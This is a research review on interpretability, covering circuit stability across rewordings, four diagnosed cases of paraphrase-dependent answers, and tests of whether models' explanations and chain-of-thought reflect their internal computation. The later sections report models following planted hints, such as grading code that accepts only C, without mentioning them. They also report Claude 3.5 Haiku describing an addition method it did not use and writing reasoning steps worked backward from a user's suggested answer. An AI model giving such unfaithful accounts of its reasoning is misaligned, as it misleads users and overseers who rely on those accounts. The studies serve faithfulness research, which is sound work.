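In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits can look very different and still do the same thing. They used a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence like A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They searched for circuits with ACDC, which goes through a model's connections one at a time and discards each one whose removal barely changes the output. They ran it 75 times on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

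Circuits for rare and common words did look different, with average overlaps between 0.37 in the largest model and 0.76 in the smallest. To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers started from a core of connections found in all five conditions (four frequency ranges and a mixture). They then added the connections found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved:

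$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the condition the connections came from}}$$

If connections found only with rare words were specialised for rare words, they would raise accuracy much less on the other conditions than on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, such connections raised accuracy by 0.733 on the other conditions and by 0.756 on their own, a ratio of 0.97. The same number of random connections raised it by 0.010. Across the five models and a second task (verb agreement), the ratio ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

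A high ratio would mean little if the method always produced one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers to follow two rules. One token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, switching off the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and switching off the MLPs did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew before they searched for circuits that these six models used different components for the two rules.

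| Circuits compared | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, same word frequency, repeated search | 0.39 | 1.02 |
| Pythia-1.4B, different word frequencies | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Two-rule models, same rule, repeated search | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Two-rule models, different rules | 0.21 | −0.06 |

For repeated searches, transfer is the circuit's accuracy on the new prompts divided by its accuracy on the old ones. The method clearly detected the two rules. But copying from a prompt and recalling a table are about as different as two computations in a small transformer can be, so the control doesn't show that the method would detect a subtler difference, such as the one Franco and colleagues describe, where the same head responds to different cues.

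Another of the team's tests provides less evidence for a shared circuit than it seems to. They took the final position's hidden state from a prompt with rare words and patched it into a prompt with common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts had equally common words. However, the patching worked best late in the network, where the state may already contain the answer.

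Wu and Barez also found a shared core when they compared seven IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small, each with 500 connections. One circuit came from averaging over 1,000 prompts, one from a single prompt, and five from what they call paraphrases of that prompt. All seven shared 66 connections, while random circuits of this size, drawn from the model's 32,491 connections, would almost never share even one. Still, the average overlap between circuits was only about 0.3. For this task, though, the "paraphrases" were other prompts from the same dataset, with different names and objects, so the core shows what the model reuses across IOI sentences in general.

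### How much of the difference comes from the search

The table above also shows why low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different word frequencies had an overlap of 0.37, but when the researchers repeated the search with fresh prompts of the same frequency, the overlap was only 0.39. Nearly all of the apparent difference was therefore noise from the search, and the circuits from repeated searches performed equally well on each other's prompts.

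This can happen because a model often has several routes that could each perform the task. ACDC removes connections one by one, and each removal changes how important the remaining ones are, so a tiny difference in the prompts can determine which route is left. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) penalised overlap between circuits during the search and found several for the same task that had little in common, although each was small and reproduced the model's behaviour.

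The choice of method matters too. On the same inputs, ACDC and EAP-IG, the gradient method that Rai and colleagues and Wu and Barez use, selected connections with an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the real one in $K$ small steps and measures at each step how sensitive the output $M$ is to an activation $a$. It then multiplies the average sensitivity by the activation's total change. Wu, Tonin and Cevher weight each step by how much the activation changed during that step:

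$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_k \qquad \text{theirs: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_k (a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

The two scores would agree if every activation changed at a constant rate, but activations in a neural network usually don't. When the researchers repeated the search on different samples of prompts, the circuits found with the new formula overlapped with one another about as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

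Search noise can't explain all the differences between circuits. It should lower the overlap between all circuits, whatever the prompt looks like, so it wouldn't sort GPT-2's prompts neatly by name order. It also wouldn't produce circuits that overlap substantially within one group of templates and hardly at all with the other group. The differences between formats are therefore probably real, but only transfer tests can address whether they affect what the circuits compute.

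### Are the two sides measuring the same thing?

The studies mostly agree when they use the same task. The repeated-sequence task in Rai and colleagues' experiments is essentially the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, and all nine pairs of variants transferred both ways. Copying apparently uses the same mechanism under most of the changes tested so far. The failures come from other tasks, mainly IOI and the box task, where the order of names or items changes and the model may need that order to find the answer.

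The two sides also change different things about the prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues replace common words with rare ones inside a fixed format, while Franco and colleagues and Wu, Tonin and Cevher change the format. Rewording a question usually does some of both. Replacing a word with a less common synonym resembles the frequency experiment, and moving a clause resembles the change of name order. A model could plausibly handle the synonym with the same circuit and the moved clause with a somewhat different one.

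How similar two circuits look also depends on the level of detail. Franco and colleagues count a connection as shared only if it carries a signal along the same direction, so a head that responds to different cues adds to the difference between two circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues count connections between whole components and say they did not test for finer differences. Both could be right about GPT-2, which may use the same head for both name orders but direct it with different signals. Similarly, when Franco and colleagues translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese, the model reused components across languages, but some of the signals were specific to one language.

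Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar trade-off between consistency and specificity across six tasks and five models. Circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs were very consistent within a task, but removing a task's circuit damaged performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent. A circuit of whole heads and MLPs might therefore transfer between two wordings only because it contains components that the model needs for almost any task.

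Finding a single circuit that works for every wording doesn't settle the dispute either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions, two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solves in different ways. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on box questions, and the box-question circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box questions, and nearly all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A circuit found on a mixture of wordings could likewise combine several mechanisms and still look faithful.

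### Tests with real rewordings

A few studies have reworded actual questions or instructions. When Wu and Barez tried circuits found from paraphrases of exam questions, they could explain how the model handled the original question with far fewer connections. This suggests that the different wordings share much of the same circuit.

But Wu and Barez also tried averaging each connection's score over the original question and its nine paraphrases, and this did no better than using the original alone. If the wordings shared one circuit and their scores differed only by noise, averaging should have helped. They suggest that averaging may dilute connections that matter only for the original wording. Their results therefore fit a partly shared circuit better than a fully shared one or entirely separate ones.

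*RESCUE* (2026) describes a method for repairing a model's errors by adjusting a small circuit, and reports mixed results on rephrased prompts. In one case, the original circuit transferred almost completely, and searching for a circuit again added only 4 points. In two others, running the whole procedure again on the rephrased prompts added 53 and 70 points. That procedure also includes further training on the new prompts, so the large gains don't necessarily mean the model used a different circuit.

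For larger models, the best evidence of stability comes from hidden states rather than circuits. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps from a model's hidden states after one question to its hidden states after another, and also tested the maps on three rewordings of the second question. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, the change a question produced was largely the same across rewordings in most layers. Similar states could come from different components, but they limit how much a difference in circuits could matter by that point in the model.

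None of this evidence concerns flips directly, because researchers generally look for circuits on prompts that the model answers correctly. One exception is the counting task in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, where Llama-3.2-3B got the original wording wrong and a "how many" wording right. A late MLP that the researchers had linked to the error contributed in the same direction both times, +1.75 in the first case and +1.06 in the second. They conclude that the error is triggered earlier in the network. This looks more like one component receiving different inputs than like two separate circuits, but it is a single comparison in a small model.

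### What would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would combine methods that researchers have so far used separately. Researchers would take rewordings that people have checked for equivalence, including some that flip the model's answer. They would search for a circuit several times on each wording, then test every circuit on every wording, keeping only the selected connections. This last restriction matters a great deal. When Bayat Makou and colleagues instead kept every output of the selected components, the accuracy of the shared core rose by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B because of connections outside the core.

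If circuits transferred between wordings as well as they do between repeated searches on one wording, the wordings would share a mechanism at that level of detail. If transfer was much worse than that in both directions, they probably would not. Deleting connections would give even clearer evidence. If deleting the connections specific to each wording made the model fail on that wording but not on the other, the model would have to be using separate routes, as the two-rule models do. To explain why rewording flips an answer, researchers would also have to copy signals from the wording the model answers correctly into the same circuit on the wording it gets wrong, and see whether this corrects the answer.

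We don't know what such an experiment would find in a current frontier model. The circuit studies whose model sizes appear above used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, many of them with fewer than 200 million, and most of the tasks have one-word answers that follow from a simple rule. A bigger model may have more alternative routes. In the Pythia models, the share of connections common to all conditions generally fell as size increased, from 74% in the smallest to 27% in the largest, while transfer stayed high. With more routes, researchers would also have to repeat each search more often to tell noise from a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues already needed about 736 hours of GPU time to find 75 circuits in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters.

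## Four diagnosed cases of answers that change with wording

Some researchers have started from a known inconsistency in a model's answers and looked inside the model for its cause. Four such cases involve chest X-rays, counting, grading and political opinions.

### Two names for fluid around the lungs

MedGemma-4B is a small Google model that answers questions about medical images. When asked "Is there pleural effusion?" about one chest X-ray, it answers with a firm yes (a margin of 8.75 for "Yes" over "No"). When asked "Is pleural fluid present?", which asks about the same condition, it answers no (a margin of −0.625). *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) investigates what changed inside the model between the two questions.

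They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state $h$ into features and then rebuilds it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

The first step produces a long list of feature activations, $f$, with ReLU setting the negative ones to zero. Each feature has a fixed direction, and the second step adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, so each state becomes a sum of a few directions. Ideally each direction stands for one recognisable property, though training doesn't guarantee this. The autoencoder in this study has 16,384 features, of which about 75 are active on a typical token. Google trained it on the general-purpose Gemma model, but it also reconstructs MedGemma's states almost perfectly.

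To diagnose a flip, researchers can compare the features for the two wordings and look for the ones that changed most. At layer 17 of 34, Feature 3818 rose from 0 for the first question to 268 for the second. Sadanandan and Behzadan then removed this change from the second question's state:

$$h' = h_{\text{reworded}} - (f_{\text{reworded}} - f_{\text{original}})\,d$$

Here $f$ is the activation of Feature 3818 and $d$ is its direction. The margin rose from −0.625 to 2.0, so the model answered yes again. This recovered 28% of the difference between the two margins. Doing the same with ten features, chosen at random from those that barely changed between the questions, recovered 8% on average. Removing such small changes should have done almost nothing, so these features are an easy comparison, and it is unclear where even the 8% came from. A feature that changed as much as Feature 3818 would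 be a better control.

It is also unclear what the feature represents. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried 16 phrasings on one X-ray and found that the feature responded strongly to questions about whether a finding is present and not at all to questions about ruling it out. But both pleural questions ask about presence, so that distinction can't explain why the feature didn't respond to one of them. In *PSF-Med* (2026), they describe the same feature as a response to formal language. Its activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" This label doesn't fit the pleural questions well either, since they are about equally formal.

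The measurements conflict too. Questions of the form "Does this show X?" produced activations of at most 50 in one study and 296 in the other. "Is there evidence of mass?" produced 0, while the more casual "Can you see a tumor?" produced 140. We therefore have better evidence that the feature affects the answer than about what it represents.

*PSF-Med* also repeats the patching experiment on 158 flips. Removing the change in Feature 3818 recovered 45% of the margin on average and reversed 23 of the flips (15%). Setting the feature to zero for every question lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Zeroing an unrelated feature with similar activity had no effect. But zeroing each of the other four features that changed most also reduced flips, by at least 18% in relative terms, so Feature 3818 is not the only feature that contributes to them.

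### Training the flips away

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried to repair the model with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to chosen layers and leaves the original weights fixed. They chose layers 15 to 19 because the feature is at layer 17. If $p$ and $q$ are the yes/no probabilities for two wordings and $y$ is the right answer, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\big] - \log p(y) - \log q(y)$$

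The part in brackets measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and the rest penalises wrong answers. When the researchers used only the bracketed part, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, which made it perfectly consistent but right only half the time.

With both parts, Sadanandan and Behzadan reduced the number of flips on 158 test questions from 23 to 7 (14.6% to 4.4%). The average margin difference fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. On X-rays from a Spanish dataset that they hadn't used for training, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%.

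However, the layers that the diagnosis pointed to were not the best ones to train. These are the results on a separate set of 355 validation questions:

| Layers trained | Average margin difference |
|---|---|
| None | 1.87 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 |
| 5 to 9 (a random choice) | 0.30 |
| All | 0.34 |
| 15 to 19 (around the feature) | 0.38 |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 |

Training layers 5 to 9 worked slightly better, and those layers are the fairest comparison because they are also a block of five. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that changing early layers prevents the sensitivity from arising, whereas changing later ones only corrects it. That's plausible, but perhaps this kind of training works almost anywhere in the first two thirds of the network. If so, the success of the repair is only weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

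A model can also become more consistent by relying less on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this in *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) by asking 98 questions with and without the X-ray. In the original MedGemma, 25.5% of answers were the same for every wording and did not change when the X-ray was removed. That share was 58.2% after consistency training on layers 15 to 19, and 78.6% after training on all layers.

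Part of this rise is inevitable because training made more answers consistent. The share of all answers that stayed the same without the image, consistent or not, rose from 55% to 65% and then 81%. About half of the right answers were "yes", so even a perfect reader of X-rays would match its image-free answer about half the time. The original model is close to that level, but the fully trained one is far above it. The paper mentions only the consistency part of the training objective, so versions also trained for accuracy may do better. Setting Feature 3818 to zero, by contrast, slightly lowered the share of answers that stayed the same when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, from 66.4% to 63.1%.

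### Ten apples

In the counting task from *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, models must count how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten. Llama-3.2-3B answers 14 with the original wording and 10 with a "how many" wording. The lens shows 10 just before layer 26 with both wordings, so the researchers place the trigger for the difference earlier in the network. With the original wording, the lens shows 14 after the MLP in layer 22, 10 in layers 24 and 25, and 14 again after the MLP in layer 26.

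However, the "10" may not be the model's count, because the lens also shows "10" at this point for lists of 11 and 12 apples. Linear probes, which recovered the number of items accurately at almost every layer, are better evidence that the model has the count. But the probes' training prompts differed only in the number of items, so a longer list always meant a longer prompt, and the probes may have detected the prompt's length instead. Testing them on a wording of a different length would help show which they detected.

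Interfering with the late MLP only partly corrected the answer. Replacing its output with its average output for lists of about ten different words changed the answer for ten apples from 14 to 11. The model answered 13 for twelve apples under the same replacement. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the corresponding MLP didn't produce the right answer for any of the six list lengths tested.

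Changing the prompt worked much better. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces made Llama-3.2-3B answer correctly, and the late MLP then pushed towards the right answer instead of the wrong one. None of these separators helped the 1B model. The list's format therefore helps trigger the error, but it can't explain why the two wordings get different answers, because both use the same space-separated list. The internal analysis used only one prompt per condition.

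### One judgement, two answer formats

Developers often use a language model to grade the output of other models, and the grade can depend on the format they ask for. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. This is a mild inconsistency at most, since 3 is the middle of the scale. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) proposes that the model forms a single judgement and then passes it through different late components for each format.

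The researchers used the same texts to trace one circuit for prompts that ask for a rating and another for prompts that ask for a label, such as yes or no. They call the connections that appear in both circuits the latent evaluator, and they call the remaining connections task formatters. To test this division, they recorded the evaluator's activations while a model rated a text highly, then inserted them while the model processed a yes/no prompt that it would normally answer "No". If these activations carry the judgement, the answer should change to "Yes".

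In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks and in 66% on the fifth. The other four models were tested in 19 combinations of model and task. The answer changed in at least 50% of cases in only three of those combinations, and in fewer than 10% in eleven.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to formatters that don't accept the inserted pattern, particularly when there are three possible labels. They acknowledge that the evaluator's own activations may instead depend on the format. That would undermine the proposal, because the formatters would have no single judgement to translate. Pushing the evaluator's state along a single direction still moved the output in tasks where inserting the whole pattern mostly failed, which supports their explanation. But the researchers didn't select texts on which the model had contradicted itself. The experiment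 therefore shows that the shared components can carry a verdict in some models, but it doesn't show that the formatters cause the contradictions people observe.

The study also measured how much the circuits change when only the wording does. In one version, the researchers reworded the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". In a second version, they also renamed labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:". As a reference point, they split the original data in half and compared the circuits from the two halves. The table gives the overlap (intersection over union, in percent) between circuits of 100 connections:

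| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6 | 67.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 61.7 | 74.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9 | 56.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 64.8 | 53.6 | 43.1 |

The average overlaps are 65%, 62% and 42%, compared with less than 7% for random sets of connections. Feldhus and colleagues describe the split-half figure as a ceiling and conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data does. But each half contains different texts, and fewer of them, whereas the reworded prompts apparently contain the same texts as the originals. If wording made no difference, the circuits for the original and reworded prompts should overlap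 by close to 100%. Rewording therefore seems to change which connections score highest. Without testing each circuit on the other wording, we can't tell whether this affects the computation.

If the proposal is right, developers could avoid the formatters by reading the judgement directly from the evaluator. Feldhus and colleagues tried this using a single direction in the evaluator's activations. On a benchmark of preferences between answers, this method did better than the model's own ratings in four of the five models. On one-to-five-star reviews of restaurants and shops, averaging the model's ratings, weighted by their probabilities, worked better than using the direction.

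### Political statements

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to rate 239 policy statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They rewrote each statement in up to six ways. Two of these reverse its meaning, by adding "not" or by using an opposite. The other four are meant to preserve it:

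- the passive voice
- an it-cleft ("It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request")
- a wh-cleft, which begins "What the organizers of events should be able to request is"
- a verb and noun in place of a single verb ("make a request for" instead of "request").

In Gemma-3-4B, the meaning-preserving rewrites typically moved the rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the type of rewrite. Asking again in the same words moved it by only 0.2 to 0.4. In all four models, clefts had a larger effect than replacing a verb with a verb and noun. But clefts also change the meaning slightly. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests that they shouldn't be able to request anything else, so someone might reasonably agree with it less than with the original.

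The larger model in each family flipped less often, partly because it leaned clearly toward one side less often. Huang and colleagues counted a flip only when the model had a clear leaning on both versions of a statement. Gemma-3-4B nearly always leaned clearly, while the 12B version did so only slightly more than half the time.

To locate the shifts, the researchers patched hidden states from the original statement into the run on the rewritten one, one layer at a time, at the prompt's last token. They scored the result by how much of the original distribution of ratings it restored:

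$$R = 1 - \frac{W(p_{\text{original}},\,p_{\text{patched}})}{W(p_{\text{original}},\,p_{\text{rewritten}})}$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means full restoration. Replacing the state in middle to late layers restored the most, and replacing only the attention or MLP output restored much less.

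This result is weaker than it seems because late states at this position already contain the answer. The point where the score starts to rise is more informative, since it shows when the effect of the wording reaches the final position. Huang and colleagues say that they found places where restoring the state is sufficient, not where the shift originates.

The evidence about unwanted shifts also comes only from the two smallest models. In the two larger ones, the researchers patched only negations and opposites, and only where the model had correctly reversed its opinion, so those experiments show how an appropriate change of answer reaches the output.

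### From a location to a repair

In all four cases, the researchers found the change in the middle or late layers, partly because they mostly examined the position where the answer starts. Any effect a rewording has earlier in the network must pass through that position to affect the answer, so a difference will show up there wherever it began.

Edits that undo more of the change also tend to locate its cause less precisely. Replacing the whole state can restore an opinion completely, but doesn't show which part of the state matters. Changing one MLP's output moved the count from 14 to 11, most of the way to 10. Removing the change in one feature left 55% of MedGemma's average margin shift unexplained and 85% of its flips in place. For grading, nobody has measured how many contradictions disappear if the evaluator's state stays the same, so we don't know how much of the inconsistency the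 proposed split explains.

The repairs that worked best did not depend on these diagnoses. Anyone could try replacing spaces with commas without knowing which MLP writes "14", and consistency training worked at least as well in layers that Sadanandan and Behzadan picked at random. The only successful repair that follows directly from a diagnosis is setting Feature 3818 to zero, which removed about a third of the flips. A stronger test would be to zero out other features that are equally active and also respond to wording, in layer 17 and other layers, and see whether Feature 3818 still has the largest effect.

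## Asking the model to explain its own reading of a question

All four diagnoses required access to a model's hidden states. It is much easier to ask the model how it understood the question, or why it answered as it did. Chat models nearly always give an explanation, and it usually sounds sensible, but it is hard to tell whether it reflects what happened inside the model.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes counting a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. A model asked which continent Kenya is in might answer "Africa" and explain that it recalled where Kenya is. That explanation is probably true, but the model could have written the same sentence whatever its hidden states contained.

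### Two ways of adding 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The attribution graph, which traces the features that influenced the answer, showed two paths instead. One used the approximate size of the two numbers to estimate that the sum was "near 92". The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths produce 95 without carrying a 1.

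The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through separate processes. It learned to explain from texts in which people describe the school method, while training also gave it a way of getting sums right, which need not be the school method. The same could easily be true of how it interprets questions. The training data contain many examples of people saying what they took a question to mean, so a model can write a convincing account of its own reading without drawing on its hidden states. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, and attribution graphs leave out part of the computation. But Haiku's explanation described a different method from the one in the graph, not just a simplified version of it.

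### Hints that change the answer

A model's explanation of its answer usually implies a prediction that researchers can test. Suppose a model gives a low agreement rating to "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request", and its explanation is that the sentence seems to rule out other documents. If that explanation is correct, adding "among other documents" should raise the rating more than an addition of similar length that doesn't change the meaning.

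That tests a factor the model cites. To test for factors it leaves out, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the answer moves to the hinted option. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists typical hints, all of which point to a wrong answer. One says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. Another is a block of metadata that gives C as the answer, and a third is grading code that accepts only C. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) mentions the hint:

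$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option where the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

This measure can understate or overstate how often the model acknowledges using a hint. Some answers would have switched without the hint because of sampling noise, so the model has nothing to acknowledge in those cases. The criterion for the Stanford hint also accepts any reference to a professor, so it would count reasoning that claims to ignore the professor's opinion as an acknowledgement.

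Anthropic researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 by adding hints to questions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. In the newer paper's own tests of open-weight reasoning models, words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. A keyword is weak evidence of an honest explanation, because a model may just be repeating the prompt. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will see far fewer signs of the hint than someone who can read the reasoning.

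How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters on cues that favoured one side of a choice. Every model stated in its reasoning that it had decided to follow the preference less often when the cue only implied the preference than when the cue spelled it out. The models also did so less often when the cue came from a tool's output than from the user.

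Rewording a question is subtler than any of these hints. If models mention an implied preference less often than an explicit one, they probably mention the effect of a passive verb or a synonym even less often, though these studies didn't test that.

Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which frontier models sometimes answered "Yes" both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". The reasoning for each answer may look fine by itself, but the two answers can't both be right, so the reasoning for at least one must either omit the cause of the answer or present a mistake as sound.

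### When the written steps do the work

Unlike an explanation given afterwards, written reasoning can affect the answer, because the model processes its earlier steps as input. Researchers test whether it does by cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error and checking whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses inserted errors and finds that the reasoning's effect on the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

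Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku worked through two math problems and found that its written steps reflected its actual calculation in only one. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64. A graph of its internal computation showed it computing the square root of 64, and it got 8 whatever answer the user suggested. In the second, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the final answer as 4. Haiku wrote down 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph showed that it got this by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to lead to the new one.

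A model can answer most of the short questions in this field without writing any steps, so these are the questions where written reasoning is least likely to show how it got its answer. The range of such questions seems to be growing, since newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more reasoning without writing it out. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model can often report the unwritten concepts that the Jacobian lens detects when asked what it is thinking about.

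### Planting a concept in the hidden state

Hint tests examine what a model says about its input. To learn whether a model can report on its hidden states, researchers have to change those states without changing the text. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) traces this line of work to a method Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025. The experiments showed that models could at least sometimes detect and describe a concept Lindsey had inserted.

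Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, took 50 random words and recorded the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" each word. Subtracting the average state for other words, $B$, gives a vector for the concept, which Lindsey then injected into a different conversation by steering:

$$v_w = h_w - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} h_b$$

The model was told that a researcher might inject a "thought" and was asked whether it detected one. To succeed, it had to answer yes, identify the concept, reply coherently and report the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model could otherwise write about bread, read its own text and infer that bread was the injected concept.

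Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could make the model's text incoherent. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode" because the models' training had never included such a task.

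Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B with 500 concepts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during an earlier part of the conversation and stopped the injection before asking the model about it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) used models that also accept images, including Qwen3-VL-8B.

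| Model | Reported an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, counting only correctly named concepts | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B, base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Qwen, 32B, told how detection might work | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | none |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different prompts and injection strengths. False alarms matter as much as detections: Gemma's base model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports didn't indicate whether one had occurred. For the third row, the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests because they suspected that training models to deny having thoughts also makes them deny injections.

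In the Qwen experiment, the model's answer depended heavily on the prompt. The injection had almost no effect on the answer when the prompt didn't explain how a model might detect one. When a poetic text replaced the explanation, the model gave "yes" a probability of 47% even without an injection.

### What the model detects

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To check for this, Lindsey injected the same concepts before unrelated questions whose right answer was "no", and Opus 4.1 didn't say "yes" more often. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, did shift towards "yes" on unrelated questions. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) counted any shift towards "yes" as a detection, and accuracy reached 97.3% for strong injections at the first layer. But those injections raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the question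 was about injected thoughts and by 3.22 when it was about plain facts, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The score for "no" was normally 3.96 higher than the score for "yes", so on average the model would still have answered "no".

Hahami and colleagues then ran a test in which a general bias towards answering "yes" wouldn't help the model. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, though only when the injection came in an early layer. The model's output therefore does depend on which sentence received the injection. But an early injection may make that sentence stand out, much as capital letters would, and a model can point to an odd sentence without monitoring its own states.

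A model can also detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models often reported an injection correctly but named the wrong concept, often "apple". Qwen3-VL-8B named the right concept in 3.3% of trials. This rose to 8.7% when the researchers still injected the concept but asked only for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detection and identification rely on largely separate mechanisms in Gemma. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that promote the answer "No". This resembles the way Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features stay active until something familiar suppresses them. Other components, in later layers, identify the concept.

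Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Claude's pattern, reported these as injections too. This alone is weak evidence against introspection, because the models had no option to report a strange prompt. But when the researchers added that option, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

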